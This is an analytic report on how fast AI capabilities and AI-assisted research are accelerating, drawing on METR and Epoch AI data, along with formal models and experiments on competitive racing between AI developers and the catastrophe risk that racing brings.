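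Better algorithms can also ease the compute shortage that limits their development. A method that trains the same model with half the compute lets a developer run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that compute efficiency appeared to be a very large component of the acceleration. Some experiments still have to be large because small ones don't always predict what will work in a frontier model.

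Judgement is another limit, and Epoch's trial suggests it is a serious one. Progress at Anthropic doubled while people were still supplying the judgement, but the need for it may keep the speed-up from growing much further. As agents finish more experiments, people have more results to interpret and more decisions to make, and this work takes up a larger share of the total research time.

Pachocki thinks models could soon contribute more of the important ideas. He compares deep learning to mathematics, where OpenAI had given its models open problems for over a year before an upgraded model suddenly began to solve them. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI could find large numbers of them as soon as 2027. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new way of training large models may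 take a great deal.

Research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Before AI helped much, developers compensated by hiring more people and buying more compute. Cotra argues that if hiring and compute purchases continue at roughly their old rates, AI has to help more each year just to maintain the new pace of progress. A single improvement in AI assistance would then give a temporary boost. For the acceleration to last, each generation of models has to increase research speed by more than it increases the difficulty of the next step.

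METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A year of progress at twice the old pace also doesn't show whether AI assistance gave Anthropic a one-time boost or started a self-reinforcing loop. After a one-time boost, Anthropic's scores would follow a steeper straight line, while a loop would make the line keep curving upwards. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which it gives as one reason its estimate may be too low.

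## How fast capabilities are advancing and how much competition explains

METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled, but the finding covers only one company and only the period since October 2025. The field had already sped up in 2024, before AI was much help to researchers, so something else must explain part of the faster pace. Competition is an obvious candidate, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time.

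### The pace since 2023

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since, according to Epoch AI. If five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon doubled every seven or eight months at the old rate and doubles every four months at the new one.

More recent scores stay close to the faster line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 the following April. The gain is about 16 points a year, or 13 if measured to early June, when GPT-5.5 Pro still had the highest score. Public models therefore gave no clear sign of a second acceleration by mid-2026. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

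Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined maths index and the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace is still increasing.

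Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, and developers haven't focused their training on that kind of work. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

METR's time horizons have grown even more. The first four figures below come from Lee. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's November update.

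| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

Horizons grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1. Assuming a 40-hour work week, they grew about 60-fold over the next 21 months. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal gives.

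These numbers are less certain than they look in the table. The human times in METR's November suite are mostly estimates, and in January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about ten-fold a year to 17-fold.

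The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, this makes the recent acceleration look larger, because the progress from GPT-4 to o1 covered the easier range and later models had to advance through the harder one.

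Costs have also fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

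### What forecasters expected and what they expect now

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

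*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a similar forecasting error. Its median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is roughly at the 40-hour mark.

After METR's report on Anthropic, some forecasters moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before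 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timeline an outlier, and describes the forecasters as a small circle whose premises remain contested. Many of them were also reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

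Forecasters' record of underestimating AI progress is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts, particularly for benchmark scores and revenue. It is weaker evidence for any particular date by which research will be automated, because that depends on abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the famous charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their agents succeed at tasks their own staff assign. At 80% reliability, Naam finds a time horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

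METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A nine-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take one hour for the person who usually does it. This difference in speed explains a large part of Naam's gap but leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

Some of the remainder comes from the kind of task METR uses. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer has to be able to score the tasks, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. It also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

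Naam's second claim, that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the charts predict, depends on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long.

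These percentages allow a rough estimate of how fast the horizon grew. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds in March = 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30

odds in October = 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85

The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.8-fold from March to October. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds, so the rise was equivalent to handling tasks about 2.8 times as long. In October, doubling the length cut the odds by only 37%, which makes the same rise equivalent to handling tasks nearly five times as long. METR's trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, would give 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months, which is between the two estimates. At this level of reliability, progress on real work at OpenAI therefore kept up with that trend, assuming researchers assigned similar work in both months.

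Both findings can be right, because agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail but are still too unreliable on short ones to go unchecked. Marcus had made the point about reliability in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calling 50% success a low bar. The average also covers big differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

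Models are further behind on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it, but METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital or a court may need years to reorganise around a tool that took months to build. This is a convincing reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than benchmark scores. It applies less to AI research, because a frontier developer can give its staff a new model the day training finishes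 and has a strong incentive to reorganise around it.

### What could have caused the acceleration

Reasoning models fit the timing of the 2024 acceleration best. OpenAI showed the first one that September, and the break between Epoch's two straight trend lines falls at about that point. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the gains from these models had come largely without larger training runs. Epoch cautions that several changes came within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and that its data can't separate their effects.

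The boost from reinforcement learning could have been temporary. Developers had previously used very little compute on it, so they could multiply that amount many times over in a year or two, but only until it rivalled the compute used for pretraining. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written around the time of GPT-5, suggested that the faster trend might end there, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the earlier trend. That had not happened by November 2026, when METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

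Higher spending on compute explains an acceleration in capabilities less well than it seems to, because the spending has grown at a steady rate. According to Import AI, American spending on compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold each year. On a scale like Epoch's, where each doubling of the time horizon adds about the same number of points, steady growth in compute should produce a steady rise in scores. For scores to rise faster, compute has to grow faster than before, or developers have to get more out of it. Training compute could still have grown faster than before, even though total spending did not, if developers moved more of their chips to training.

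There is more disagreement about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, and much of the rest could be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR, which saw the internal data, is confident that compute growth wasn't the cause. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement while the best evidence remains secret.

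Help from AI can't explain the speedup in 2024. Matheus Popst argues in an Alignment Forum comment that the index sped up at least 18 months before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 made researchers noticeably faster. Even in the spring of 2026, Todd thought AI had raised researchers' productivity by about 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He thought a one-off jump in training compute or Anthropic catching up was a likelier explanation for Claude Mythos Preview than help from AI. METR's later finding makes help from AI the leading explanation for Anthropic's progress since October 2025, but not for the field's earlier speedup.

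### How much of this competition causes

No study isolates the effect of competition on how fast AI capabilities advance. The best anyone can do is ask, for each cause of progress, whether a developer without rivals would have done the same thing at the same time.

Without competition, spending on compute would probably not have grown as fast. Investors have funded several contenders at once because nobody knows which will win, and Meta raised its budget without a precise plan for its products. A monopolist might also have spent heavily on something so valuable, but it could have waited for cheaper chips. The nearest thing to a test is Google's decision to hold back its conversational model until ChatGPT threatened its search engine.

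The case that competition drove progress is weaker for reasoning models. OpenAI had reasons to want a model that could solve harder problems whether or not anyone else was trying to build one. Competition did more to spread the method, as with DeepSeek's R1. Once several companies were improving the same technique, each could build on what the others had revealed. Any developer would like AI to make research cheaper, though one without rivals could spend longer checking the results.

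How much of the pace competition explains is very uncertain. Suppose growth in compute and better algorithms each contribute half of the pace. Competition then causes a quarter of the pace if it is responsible for half of the growth in compute and none of the gains in algorithms, but half of the pace if it is responsible for half of both. Either assumption is defensible, and nobody has measured the shares. An estimate near zero is hard to reconcile with how companies responded to ChatGPT and R1, while one near 100% assumes that nobody would have pursued reasoning models or larger training runs without competitors.

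The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also competed to outdo each other's time horizons. This competition draws research towards code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and so makes measured progress faster than general progress. WeirdML, the one measure in Epoch's study that didn't accelerate, is also the one that developers had least reason to train for.

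### What rivalry wastes

Competition can also slow the field down. When a company keeps a method secret, its rivals have to rediscover it with their own staff and chips. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report probably have this effect, since rivals must now spend time and compute working out the redacted material.

Dividing the chips has a cost too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If research speed follows that pattern at every scale, it is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.7. Now compare one laboratory that owns all the chips with three that own a third each. Each of the three works at 46% of the single laboratory's speed. Their combined speed depends on n, the share of the second and third laboratories'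 work that is new and that the others can use:

speed of the field = 0.46 × (1 + 2n)

In this model, which assumes the total number of chips is fixed, the field moves at 46% of the single laboratory's speed if all of the rivals' work is either duplicated or secret (n = 0). If none of it is (n = 1), the field moves 39% faster than the single laboratory would, because small teams get more out of each chip. The two speeds are equal when n is about 0.58, so competition slows research if more than about two fifths of the rivals' work is duplicated or secret.

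But the total supply of compute isn't fixed, and this matters more. If competition tripled it, each of the three laboratories would have as many chips as a single developer would have had, and the field would advance at least as fast even if they duplicated all of each other's work. Competition could therefore speed up the field even if most of the effort were wasted. American compute spending grew nearly six-fold in two years, but nobody knows how much of that growth would have happened with one developer.

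By the same rule, a developer that gives half of its chips to customers does research at about 62% of the speed it could reach with all of them. The customers' payments buy more chips later, so serving them can slow research this year and speed it up the next. Researchers face a similar trade-off, because their own agents use chips that could run experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

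### Releasing sooner and discovering sooner

Competition can push a company to release finished models sooner without speeding up its research. Suppose a developer used to hold each new model for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and now holds it for two. The public would get five months of progress at once, worth about six points on Epoch's index at the current pace. Spread over two years, that would add three points a year to the public trend, nearly half of its rise from eight to 15 points a year. This boost could happen only once, because a company can't release a model before finishing it.

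More frequent releases can create a similar illusion, since small steps follow the underlying trend more closely than large ones. Epoch checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records, so that a month with many releases didn't count as fast progress, and still found the 2024 acceleration. But the check uses release dates, so it doesn't correct for shorter delays between finishing a model and releasing it.

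Public charts may have understated how much AI progress sped up in 2026, because they miss part of any speed-up that stays inside the companies, as Mowshowitz noted in Anthropic's case.

To separate the effect of shorter release delays from that of faster research, researchers would need the date each model finished training and its score on that date. If scores rise faster by release date than by training date, companies are shortening their delays. If scores have started rising faster by both dates, research itself has sped up. METR had this information for three unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has published it for the whole field over several years.

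Even a complete set of dates wouldn't show why research sped up. Researchers could look at whether companies moved chips from serving customers to training, started training runs earlier or dropped experiments in the months after a rival surprised them, as with R1 or Gemini 3. The public record mostly shows companies taking the easier step of releasing products sooner, as Altman did with some releases after R1.

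## What formal models and experiments say about racing

Researchers can't observe how much slower AI would have advanced in the last few years without competition, but in a formal model they can remove a rival or shrink the prize and calculate how the other developers would respond. The results depend on payoffs and risks that the researchers have to assume, so they are more useful for explaining why developers might hurry than for measuring how much competition speeds them up.

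Formal work on racing began around 1980, when economists started to model patent races. In these models, several firms spend money on research, the first to succeed gets the patent, and the others get little. Part of what each firm gains by hurrying comes at its rivals' expense, so together they may spend more than the invention justifies. In a race to build AGI, hurrying may also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner.

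### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote an early and influential model of this danger, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

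score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about one another. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, so differences in skill can outweigh differences in caution.

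| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger in these examples, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge. Suppose two teams with e = 1 both know that the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with anything below 0.2. It would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up can't overtake it even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader that was 1 ahead could take every precaution and still win.

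Teams that know nothing about the race can't tell whether it is close. Cutting safety a little probably won't change who wins, but it will make the AI more dangerous if the team was going to win anyway.

Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and µ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if they know everything and 78% if they know only their own capability. More teams can also make the race slightly safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

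Frontier developers are closest to the column in which everyone knows everything, because they can read one another's benchmark scores and the top AI model typically changes within weeks. But the teams in this formal model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. Real companies can change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

### When two firms can hold each other back

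In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk either stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

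The firms can race, always moving at full speed, or pace, which means advancing together no faster than safety does. Whether each pattern is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings on a disaster, compared with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit both firms get if they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, racing is worth the danger even for the two firms jointly, and only racing is stable. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so only pacing is stable. Between the cutoffs, either pattern can be stable.

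With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a slightly more advanced firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, because it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

Restraint is therefore easier when the danger is greater. Faster safety progress also helps, because a firm gives up less speed by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, previously too low to sustain pacing, would then be high enough to rule out racing. But even firms that are willing to pace will race if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, because they would remain in danger for too long while waiting for safety to catch up.

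All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In an extension of the formal model, a firm learns about its rival's new AI model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed and AI models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can notice, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing may therefore last only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is, and below the lower one, it can't last however short the delay is.

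Real developers have held back finished models for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR inspect it.

This advice seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous, but the effect of that knowledge depends on whether firms can respond to each other later. If they choose only once, knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety. If they can respond later, they can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back. The second case better describes companies that release several models a year, at least until one of them is close enough to AGI to expect no further rounds.

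### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research, puts 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. In the model, laboratories that race put 50% into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their combined expected payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%.

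Research slows down much less than one might expect when a laboratory cuts its research share. If x is the share and T the number of months to finish, then

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the racing share of 50% and T₀ is 18 months. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so at a fixed share the pace it can support doubles every year, which makes γ = ln 2 / 12. If the research share falls from 50% to 25%:

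e^(γT₀) = 2^(18/12) = 2.83

(50/25)^0.5 = 1.41

1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59

T = 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months

Halving research therefore delays the laboratory by only about four months. Research continues at 71% of the old pace, which by itself would stretch 18 months to about 25, but the slower laboratory also has more chips when it reaches the later stages, which shortens the delay by about three months.

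Because cuts have so little effect, the common rule has to be extreme, allowing only 0.06% of compute for research. Installed compute would grow about 2,900-fold over the 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of a laboratory's compute would be more than all it owned at the start. In the model, this growth continues whatever the laboratories do. In practice, it might not if they had almost stopped improving their products, since customers and investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres.

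| Scenario | Compute for research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three under the best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three under a common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard:

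chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month's delay if it lowers the total by at least 0.0025, which just makes up for receiving their payoff later. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the total falls by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger its own research adds.

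It is hard to say how much of the catastrophe risk comes from the contest, because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all of the danger they add reinforce each other. If Gan removes only the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Neither share is right by itself, and their average is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

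In this model, an extra laboratory makes the others hurry because it adds a rival for the prize and because each laboratory then takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger. Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own compute and that the total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the research share can fall as laboratories join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

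Full openness has the opposite effect. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, research by any of them would advance them all together, so none could get ahead. Each would then weigh the whole danger against its own impatience and slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best methods private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the laboratories published.

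If one laboratory holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if all three followed the same limit. When one cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The three wouldn't follow the limit voluntarily, because each would gain by speeding up again.

More safety work helps, but the laboratories offset some of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, when the safety share rises from 5% to 25% for every laboratory, the laboratories increase research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

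This model's most striking numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 50% research share and then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would pick it. The model therefore isn't evidence that a real race would take 18 months or end in catastrophe three times out of four. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the laboratories choose a 50% share. The model also assumes that laboratories get no value from serving customers during the takeoff, although real companies give revenue as one of their main reasons for releasing models quickly.

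The comparisons between scenarios are more useful. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule under each of the three limits Gan tries. This follows from the structure of the contest, but exactly how much less depends on his inputs.

### People playing the race

Models of this kind assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple race. Participants played in pairs, and in each round both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

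Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who reused the game, set out its payoffs in full. The player who is further ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, and players who tie split it. Each round also pays between 0.6 and 2.4 points, with Unsafe always paying more than Safe. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything:

chance of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

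The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The choice was hard because each player could gain by being slightly less careful than the other, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe average 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe average 27. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe averages 49, less than if both had always chosen Safe. But in a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize with only a 7% chance of a setback, for an average of about 103 points.

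Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, at least when the two were level. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

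The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But for participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

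The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone needs to test them on new participants. Real developers also have investors, staff and more than one rival, unlike the participants. Still, copying a rival's last move makes sense in a game where a small advantage decides the outcome, and this large effect is less likely to be due to chance than the effect of falling behind. If companies behave the same way, one developer's visible shortcuts or restraint could spread to the others.

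Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game, and their results give reason not to use such models as stand-ins for people. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing only how it recorded its answers, could change its later choices. Models that chose Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind.

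### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side does best by doing what the other does. The best outcome for both is to hold back together, and the worst for either is to hold back alone. Players in a stag hunt therefore mainly need to trust each other, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs, such as an enforced agreement.

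Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and change it step by step into a stag hunt. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
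| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation makes restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change adds danger only when both countries race, which makes a race worse for everyone but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma, because each country still does better by racing whether or not its rival races. The second change matters more because it makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back no longer gains by racing. The last change makes restraint strictly better, but it depends on cooperation working, which supporters of racing would dispute.

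Even in the final version, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will also hold back. The exact fraction matters little because the payoffs are only rankings, but the example shows that each side's best choice in a stag hunt depends on what it expects the other to do.

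*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leader and a laggard, and represents the winner's advantage as a number, W. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if the other player wins safely. A simplified version shows how W determines what kind of game the players face. Suppose two players are equally matched, and racing against a rival who holds back raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both players with nothing.

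If both hold back, each gets 1 − 0.5W on average. A player who races alone gets

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − W) = 0.88 − 0.2W

Racing alone is better only if W is more than 0.4. Above that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 0.12 and 0.4 it is a stag hunt, and below 0.12 a player does better to hold back even if the rival races. These three ranges resemble Fudenberg and Koh's three regions, although the two models share few details. The result is just as sensitive to the chance of disaster. If a winner who raced causes a disaster 5% of the time, racing alone is better whenever W is above 0.13. If it happens 50% of the time, racing alone is never better, even if losing is as bad as a disaster.

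Someone who thinks the first AGI will bring permanent domination and probably won't cause a disaster should therefore see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects a short lead and serious danger should see it as a stag hunt. Commercial leads have been short so far, which suggests that W is modest at present, though it could rise sharply if AI takes over AI research. Estimates of the danger range from a few percent to 75%.

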